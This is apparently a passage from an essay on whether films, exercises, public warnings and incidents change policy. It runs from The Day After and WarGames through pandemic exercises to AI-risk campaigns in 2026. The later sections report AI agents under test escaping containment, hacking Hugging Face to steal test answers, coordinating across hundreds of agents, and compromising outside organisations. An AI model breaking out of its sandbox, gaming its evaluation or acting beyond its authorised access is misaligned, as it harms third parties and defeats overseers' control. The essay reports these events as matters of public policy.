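ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million people and 62% of the households watching television at the time. ABC called the film apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". One of Reagan's defence officials had claimed that everyone could survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Meyer also hoped the film would prevent Reagan's re-election, but Reagan won the next election, carrying 49 states.

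Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, used the broadcast to recruit. They organised viewing parties, vigils and helplines, and doctors who supported them appeared on more than 150 television programmes in two days. Conservatives feared that the film would cause panic, but the helplines received few calls.

Two research teams measured the reaction and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on defence and nuclear war changed little, and the one surprising change was a rally of support that helped Reagan. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in how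 salient nuclear war was to people, how likely they thought it was, and whether they expected or even wanted to survive one.

These results are compatible, because someone can think about nuclear war more often and still favour the same policy. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. Overpeck cites polls from 1982 in which up to eight in ten Americans already supported one. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it, and a film could make nuclear war look worse without easing that doubt.

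Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to help prevent a war after the broadcast, but were more likely to say they intended to try. The survey did not establish how many later acted. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity affected them too, which is plausible because newspapers had covered the argument about the film for weeks. But West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks the day after that. A before-and-after survey over the same fortnight cannot fully separate the film's effects from those of such news.

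There is also little sign of a lasting change in beliefs. Powell reports in a University of Chicago thesis that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. *Images and Risks of Nuclear War*, a review of surveys, found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in the four decades since Hiroshima.

### What moved Reagan?

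A film that fails to persuade 100 million viewers can still affect policy if it persuades the president. Reagan saw *The Day After* six weeks before it aired, because ABC's legal department had sent it to the White House on request, according to Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023). Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Advocates usually quote only those words, but he went on to write that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy, and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

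Several things besides the film *The Day After* had already brought nuclear war to Reagan's attention, or did so within weeks. The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* notes that people nonetheless tend to assume he was especially open to the film because he had been an actor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan receives intensive briefings on how a president would command nuclear forces |
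| March 1982 | The government rehearses a nuclear war in an exercise called Ivy League 82 |
| April 1982 | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| 10 October 1983 | He watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer |
| 18 November 1983 | The defence secretary and General John Vessey brief him on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack |
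| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| January 1984 | Reagan calls for dialogue with the Soviet Union in a televised speech |

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* covers the early briefings and Ivy League 82. Together with the radio address, they show that Reagan already knew nuclear war was unwinnable before he saw the film.

Reagan's diary entry for 18 November is more revealing than the famous one. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to tell them it had no such intention. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, discussed having a small group of experts help set up channels to Moscow. In the same entry he called *The Day After* "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planned to "take it over" by arguing that it showed why his policies had to continue. Shultz made that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast.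 Reagan therefore connected his one new step towards the Soviet Union with Soviet fear rather than with the film.

Able Archer may have contributed to that view of the Soviets, although historians dispute how close it came to disaster. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* says that Reagan was briefed on this fear on 18 November, but his diary for that day describes a briefing on America's own plans. The review also mentions a member of the Soviet leadership who remembered no war alert. Reagan did take the wider scare seriously. He concluded that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" while the intelligence agencies were still divided (National Security Archive, 2013). If Able Archer changed American policy, it did so by unintentionally frightening the Soviets.

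Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still sent the new missiles to Europe. But Overpeck links the film to Reagan's order to speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. If that is right, the film's clearest effect on policy was to strengthen a programme that many freeze campaigners opposed. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Watching the film at Camp David, which left him depressed, may have been one of many reasons he signed, but nobody has found a document that connects the film to the treaty.

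### WarGames: a question with an answer due

Such a document exists for *WarGames*. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs what happened from interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library.

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his index cards, described the plot in detail and asked Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it. A week later he told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think".

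Vessey could answer so quickly because he had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham had worked at the NSA and knew it was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so he assumed others could do the same to America. He was also a friend of Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could move freely through a shared network.

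Ware had also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that a teenager could break into a military computer by phone, so they asked Ware, who had worked on the real computer's software. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. Officials had largely ignored Ware's paper for 16 years before its warning reached the president through the film.

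Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings followed, ending with a presidential directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive set up a steering group of cabinet members and, under that group, a committee that had to report every year on the state of computer security. The defence secretary became responsible for carrying out the policy, and the director of the NSA was to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards.

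This is a stronger causal case than *The Day After* because a historian can check each step. The question has a date, Vessey had to answer it, and a review and a signed document followed. Without the question, Vessey would not have given an answer that week. By contrast, when Vice President Vance did not know whether America could pause AI development, no official had to find an answer for him.

The policy also had sources other than the film. The directive replaced an earlier one, PD-24, and continued some of its programmes. According to a later NSA memo quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the NSA "engineered" the directive to take responsibility for computer security away from a civilian agency. The directive's text gives this some support. The new committee was to be chaired by the assistant secretary of defence who handled communications and intelligence, which was Latham's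 own job, and the NSA provided its permanent staff. Both accounts could be true, with Reagan's question giving the subject priority and the officials best placed to answer it writing a directive that gave them more power.

BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* reports that legislators watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on computer security. But Congress would probably have taken up the subject soon anyway, because in the summer of 1983 the press also discovered that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

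The directive did not last in its original form. It gave a secret military agency authority over civilian computers, and Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected. In 1987 Congress passed his bill returning unclassified civilian systems to what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The film had brought the issue to the president's attention, but Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that it then vanished from high-level politics. When hackers attacked government networks a dozen years after the directive, senior officials in the Clinton administration were shocked by what they took for a new threat.

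### Two films about the climate

The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows global warming shutting down an ocean current and bringing on an ice age within days. Soon after its release, the climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow (2004)*. People who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not, and more willing to act on it. But only about one adult in ten had seen it, so national opinion did not shift. Viewers had also chosen to see the film, so some may have been more worried to begin with, although Leiserowitz allowed for differences such as political views.

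British researchers avoided part of this problem by questioning 300 cinema-goers in Norwich at screenings of the film. Viewers left more concerned and keener to act. But they also thought climate change less likely to cause extreme events than they had before, apparently because the film's instant ice age made such events look like fiction. In discussion groups a month later, people who had wanted to act often did not know what they could do.

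*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary in which the former vice president Al Gore presents the evidence for global warming. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that watching it increased people's knowledge, their concern and their willingness to cut their own emissions. When she contacted some of them again a month later, that willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

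The economist Grant Jacobsen looked at purchases instead of intentions. In the two months after the film's release, sales of voluntary carbon offsets (payments for cutting emissions elsewhere) rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, compared with areas further away. This is good evidence that the film changed behaviour, because it doesn't rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Offsets were also cheap and could be bought in a few minutes, which helped. But there was little sign that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

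None of these studies measured effects on legislation. In 2009, three years after Gore's film, the House passed a bill to cap America's greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never passed it. Most of the film's measured effects had faded long before then.

### Rehearsing a pandemic

Exercises should have an advantage over films, because participants are often the people who must fix whatever goes wrong. Britain and the United States each rehearsed an influenza pandemic shortly before Covid-19, and official inquiries have since examined the results of those exercises.

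In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency groups took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they dealt with the seventh week of a simulated outbreak that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that nobody could be confident the social care system would cope with patients moved out of hospitals to free beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many without a coronavirus test.

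The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 to work on the report's lessons. Officials drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. By June 2020, however, the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons. The board did not meet for about a year from late 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office found that 56 of the 94 staff in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had been assigned to those preparations.

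Completing the list would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead rather than to stop transmission. Cygnus was built on the same assumption, and players who accept a script's premise seldom discover that it is wrong. Earlier in 2016, health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in a smaller exercise called Alice, but influenza continued to dominate national planning.

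The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 under the Department of Health and Human Services. Federal agencies and twelve states responded to a simulated outbreak of a new influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. In the scenario, it would kill 586,000 Americans. The department's draft report, which the New York Times disclosed in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money to respond, and an industry that could not make enough masks and other equipment. All three problems recurred within months, during the Covid-19 pandemic. States competed with each other for masks, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over leadership of the response from the health department in mid-March, when the virus was already widespread.

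White House officials later pointed to an order on influenza vaccines that President Trump had signed in September 2019. The order was a reasonable step, but it did not address the masks or the chain of command. The department had little time to act compared with Britain, which had more than three years. It drafted its report in October, and the first American case of Covid-19 followed in January.

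Both exercises predicted a good deal correctly, which suggests that officials can learn from a fictional crisis, including one about AI. It also means that the weak point was what happened after the exercises ended.

### Exercises for an audience

Film-makers have recently turned exercises on other subjects into entertainment. In *War Game* (2024), former officials respond to a disputed presidential election in a mock White House Situation Room. According to Claremont McKenna College, they have six hours to get Congress to certify the result while extremists, including rogue members of the military, storm the Capitol. A veterans' group staged the exercise on 6 January 2023, with a former governor of Montana playing the president. The real certification in January 2025 went smoothly because the losing candidate had conceded, so it did not test whether the government had learned anything from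 the film.

Sky's *The Wargame*, which began on British television on 21 September 2026, follows former MPs who play a cabinet facing an attack by Russia. According to TechRadar's *The Wargame uses AI-generated footage to simulate Russian missile attacks*, producers direct the Russian side while the British players decide on the spot. Because former ministers are no longer responsible for a department, they can speak frankly on camera, but they also lack the authority to fix the problems they found.

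### When something follows

Dramas and exercises seem more likely to change policy when someone with the power to act watches or takes part, a remedy is available, and a particular official has to follow up.

| | Who could act | Available remedy | Who had to follow up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | the president | none that both sides accepted | nobody | no clear change in policy |
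| *WarGames* | the president | security standards and an organisation to enforce them | Vessey, then Latham | a directive within 15 months, which Congress partly reversed |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | each viewer | carbon offsets | nobody | a rise in sales that faded |
| Exercise Cygnus | ministers and senior officials | 22 specific lessons | a board, until its staff were needed elsewhere | eight lessons completed by June 2020 |
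| Crimson Contagion | federal and state officials | more equipment and a clear chain of command | the health department, which could not settle either alone | little change before Covid-19 |

Access to a decision-maker was not enough by itself, since Reagan watched both films of 1983. *WarGames* left him unsure whether hackers could break into a military computer, which someone could find out. *The Day After* left him with no such question, because he already agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, and no general could settle the argument over prevention in a week.

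A remedy is easier to adopt if officials have prepared it in advance. Latham and Ware had been thinking about computer security for years, so they knew what they wanted when Reagan asked his question. The draft legislation from Cygnus was likewise ready when Parliament needed it. But the people who have a remedy ready are often those who will gain from it, as the NSA did, and a government in a hurry may not ask who else should be in charge.

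In Britain, all three conditions held and still were not enough. Ministers knew the results of Cygnus, the lessons were specific, and a board was responsible for them. Then the government moved the staff to a more urgent problem. An official responsible for follow-up therefore also needs time and money that nobody can easily divert, and preferably a deadline for reporting to someone outside the department.

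Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these films and exercises because something notable followed. Reagan watched more than 300 films at Camp David during his presidency, most of which had nothing to do with policy. A fair test would have to include every film and exercise that warned a leader about a real danger, but most of the ones that led to nothing have left no record.

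## Do direct warnings and real incidents work better?

People who fear AI can also say so directly, without a scenario or a film, and say what they want done. A plain warning fits into a headline or a short meeting, and people who would disagree about the steps in *AI 2027* can sign the same sentence. But one sentence can't explain how the harm would happen, so listeners have to judge it by who signed it. Researchers, campaigners and company employees have issued several such warnings since 2023. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

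### Four warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They did not ask for any particular law, so a government could agree with them without changing anything. Later that year Britain hosted a summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. But in December 2025 Britain's technology department still maintained that existing rules covered AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

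By late 2024 only one sitting legislator anywhere, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI and had changed his mind about regulating it. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quoted him as saying that fear was not enough to legislate on and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

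In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Lieu could now point to a harm. He and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had concluded at the 2025 hearing that "we have to win this race", introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of very capable models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown.

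The Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*, issued the second warning in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists an unusual mixture of signatories, including five Nobel laureates, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed soon after the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The White House was unreceptive. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

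The call had more visible results in Britain. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour parliamentarian who had signed it urged the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in Congress. Their bill would also pause the training of models above a set amount of computing power until a federal review system existed, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill was still in committee after the midterms.

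The third warning came from employees of the leading AI developers, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. The signatories feared that AI systems would begin to design their successors faster than anyone could understand or control.

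They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

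IFP, an American think tank, points out that the signatories did not justify their main claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to "pace" it is a good remedy. It also considers "pacing" too vague to guide policy. IFP's own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Amodei later supplied some of the missing detail in a November essay that proposed principles for a law, including audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

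The fourth warning was spoken, at a closed briefing on 16 September 2026 to which Sanders invited members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI had begun to design better AI, so "we need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) explains that nobody took a transcript or sworn testimony because this was a briefing and not a hearing.

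Almost everyone who came to the briefing was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species should be taken seriously, but that Congress was not ready to seek a global solution. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that Kennedy also tried to pass his own kill-switch bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Sanders announced his proposed ban around the time of the briefing, but IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he was already planning it the week before, so he did not get the idea from Hinton that day.

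### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, takes the same warning to legislators in person. One of its policy advisers describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) how she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. At first she looked for those with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to parliamentarians she had no connection with. She followed up persistently when they did not answer, and at the end of each meeting she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

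Her account is also rare first-hand evidence of what politicians know. She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI. Parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

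A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez starts by handing the politician the 2023 statement and waiting while they read the signatories' names. If she began by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she would have only her own authority to rely on. She then explains that developers do not write a modern AI system line by line and do not fully understand it, which she sums up as "AI is grown, not built". She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. Press cuttings and a poll help show that constituents care.

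She often hears the same objections. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up valuable shares to do so. The 2023 sentence is more useful in a private meeting than it was as a public appeal, because someone can explain it and ask for something specific.

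ControlAI asks politicians to sign its own statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three employees worked on this in Britain. lgonza calls the campaign one of the fastest of its kind in recent British politics, but this assessment is not independent. Its authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

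García Martínez reported that one in three of the people she briefed signed, and lgonza puts the later rate at 48.5% among those who did not already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings with one politician each would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed by email or before their meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting may be more open to the message than those who ignore four emails. Nobody has compared them with similar politicians who received no briefing.

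The statement is easier to sign than it first appears. Its first sentence reports what scientists and chief executives have said about extinction, and its last asks the government to keep Labour's manifesto promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The middle goes further and commits signatories to the claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". This wording may matter. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that policymakers accept economic costs more readily once they treat a technology as a security problem. It also reports that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back an outright ban.

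Several supporters did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it, including a former Conservative science minister (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*; lgonza). Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argued for a ban in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI (Browne 2026). On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence.

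None of this had become law by early December. The government rejected the kill switch, and Sobel's bill had no government support when the Commons scheduled its second reading for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Backbenchers' bills rarely pass. lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with a much larger one, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" of 2005, which persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law. Parliament passed the law within four years. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during that campaign, whereas ControlAI's supporters had sent some 10,000 emails in Britain, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures.

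ControlAI has begun to repeat the method abroad. In Canada, more than 30 MPs and senators support its call for an international ban, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits its work there with a series of parliamentary hearings. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices by spring 2026.

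### The incidents and what followed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation. In OpenAI's case, two models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

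Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response to the disclosure and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not deliberately escaped.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
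| Mid-July | Hugging Face reports a break-in | Disclosure |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Disclosure |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Warning |
| Late July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Political act |
| Late July | Anthropic reports that its models reached three organisations | Disclosure |
| Late August | Investigators report that about 700 agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face | Disclosure |
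| 3 September | The sponsors of three state AI laws call the incidents a "warning shot" | Warning |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his bill in the Commons | Political act |
| By 11 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction | Warning |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions about the attack | Political act |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs members of Congress | Warning |
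| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | Political act |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Election |
| 30 November | Burnham warns of a "tipping point" | Warning and political act |

The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. Trump had written earlier in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But his administration had already restricted advanced models before the first disclosure. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Officials were responding to what the models could do, so the government could act without waiting for an incident.

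### Did opinion move?

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat the same questions. Two American series do this. They are the Bentley University–Gallup survey, which Gallup reports in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and a project led by Rutgers University, whose latest results are in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*.

| Share of Americans who | Earlier | 2026 | Series |
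|---|---|---|---|
| think AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% | Gallup |
| think so, aged 18 to 29 | 30% (2023), 36% (2025) | 47% | Gallup |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% | Gallup |
| trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% | Gallup |
| are angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% | Rutgers |
| are confident that AI acts in the public interest, Democrats | 56% (late 2024) | 44% | Rutgers |
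| are confident that AI acts in the public interest, Republicans | 45% (late 2024) | 56% | Rutgers |

Americans were about as negative about AI in 2026 as in 2023, after warming to it for two years in between. Only the youngest adults became much more negative over the whole period. The rise in anger in the Rutgers series is larger, but Rutgers used an online panel that people choose to join, so small differences are unreliable.

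The dates rule out the incidents as the cause of these changes. Rutgers dates its latest figures to August, but it interviewed people between 5 July and 1 August. OpenAI's disclosure came more than halfway through that period, and Coxon and Hinton spoke weeks after it ended. Gallup ran earlier rounds of its survey in April and May. If it did the same in 2026, nobody in its sample had heard of the break-in.

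Much else happened between late 2024 and July 2026 that could have made people angry. More Americans came to expect job losses. Towns fought over data centres, and Landes writes that the voters who restricted them in November were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute called for its ban, and *The AI Doc* was released in cinemas and then for home viewing. Respondents who tell Rutgers that they are angry about AI may be thinking of any of these, or of something in their own lives, such as a family member's job search.

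A survey in October would have had the opposite problem, because by then the incidents and the warnings had both happened and their effects would have been hard to separate. The warnings were also partly about the incidents. Company employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Hinton used the break-in as his example, so someone who became worried after hearing him was responding to both. Weekly polling with one fixed question could show whether opinion moved more in late July, when people had mainly the incident to react to, or in September, when the insiders spoke. Asking the same question in countries that had the same news but few disputes about data centres would help separate the effect of those disputes.

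A stable average can also hide changes within groups. In the Rutgers series, overall confidence in AI stayed at 46%, but the more confident party became the less confident one. Trump returned to office between the two surveys and made winning the AI race a priority, so some respondents may have been judging his policy. If so, opinion on AI may have begun to divide along party lines, as it did on climate change. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so the parties had not yet divided on that question.

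### Do only events move politics?

The events of 2026 lend some support to the view that politicians act only after something goes wrong. By 2024 Lieu had heard every argument and wanted an example of concrete harm, and he helped write a bill once he had one. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of a House subcommittee had already voiced fears about AI at a roundtable in April. But according to SBS, it was the break-in that led both parties' leaders to reopen talks on earlier AI proposals. Ted Cruz, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, hoped to hold a committee vote on a bill on catastrophic risks, but he was not sure the parties could agree.

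The reply is that people need some background knowledge to understand what an event means. Denise's brother, who has never heard her explanation of how AI goals go wrong, might read about the Hugging Face incident and conclude that companies need better passwords. The early coverage suggests that many people reacted that way. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, says she was astonished at "how far down I had to scroll" to find the story in July. By mid-September the same incident was at the centre of a briefing in Congress.

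Two things had changed in between. The first was that new information had emerged about the event itself. Investigators had found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged some 70,000 messages, a figure that a member of the House of Lords soon used to argue for stronger testing powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The second was that insiders had begun to say publicly what they thought the event meant. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gives Coxon the credit, though a campaigner has an interest in believing that warnings work. The warnings did reach some people directly. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped suddenly on her way home from the school run when she saw the insiders' posts on her phone.

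Earlier communication also affects which remedies are ready when a crisis comes. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a crisis opens a brief "window" in which politicians adopt solutions that specialists have already prepared. Sobel's kill-switch amendment is a good example. He proposed it four months before the break-in, and in September Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter of ControlAI, proposed a similar one in the Lords, where he could cite a real incident. IFP thinks that a government without prepared solutions could respond to public alarm with a crude measure, such as a broad ban on data centres.

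But people who already favor a remedy will tend to see every event as a reason to adopt it, as the NSA did after *WarGames*. Miotti cites the summer's incidents in support of a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's case arose from a badly configured test, which stricter testing rules would address much more directly. Legislators who have heard only one explanation of AI risk may not notice that one remedy fits the case better than the other.

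Burnham had both a real incident and a direct warning. In late November a cyberattack disrupted Britain's welfare department, and he told MPs that AI tools had made it possible, though investigators did not yet know who was responsible. The AI Security Institute had also advised him that AI could become too capable for people to control, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. He telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and proposed four international guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The guardrails include human control and independent checks on developers, but not the ban that more than 70 parliamentarians had requested.

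Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. His government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign an agreement in Manchester in late November 2027. Hinton gave Congress a year, which will run out two months before then.

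## What do experiments show about changing minds?

Polls could not separate the effect of the 2026 warnings from that of the incidents. An experiment can separate such effects because the researchers decide who receives which information. If they randomly assign people to read either a scenario about AI or an article about gardening, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so a clear difference in their later answers must come from the reading. Few experiments of this kind have been about AI risk, and the largest effect on policy views came from one about satellites instead.

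### How a story might change a mind

Scenarios and films rely on narrative persuasion, a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from absorption in a story rather than from explicit argument. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". While a reader pictures the committee in *AI 2027* arguing over Agent-4, she is not looking for flaws in the forecast behind the scene. Afterwards she may remember the meeting somewhat as if she had attended it.

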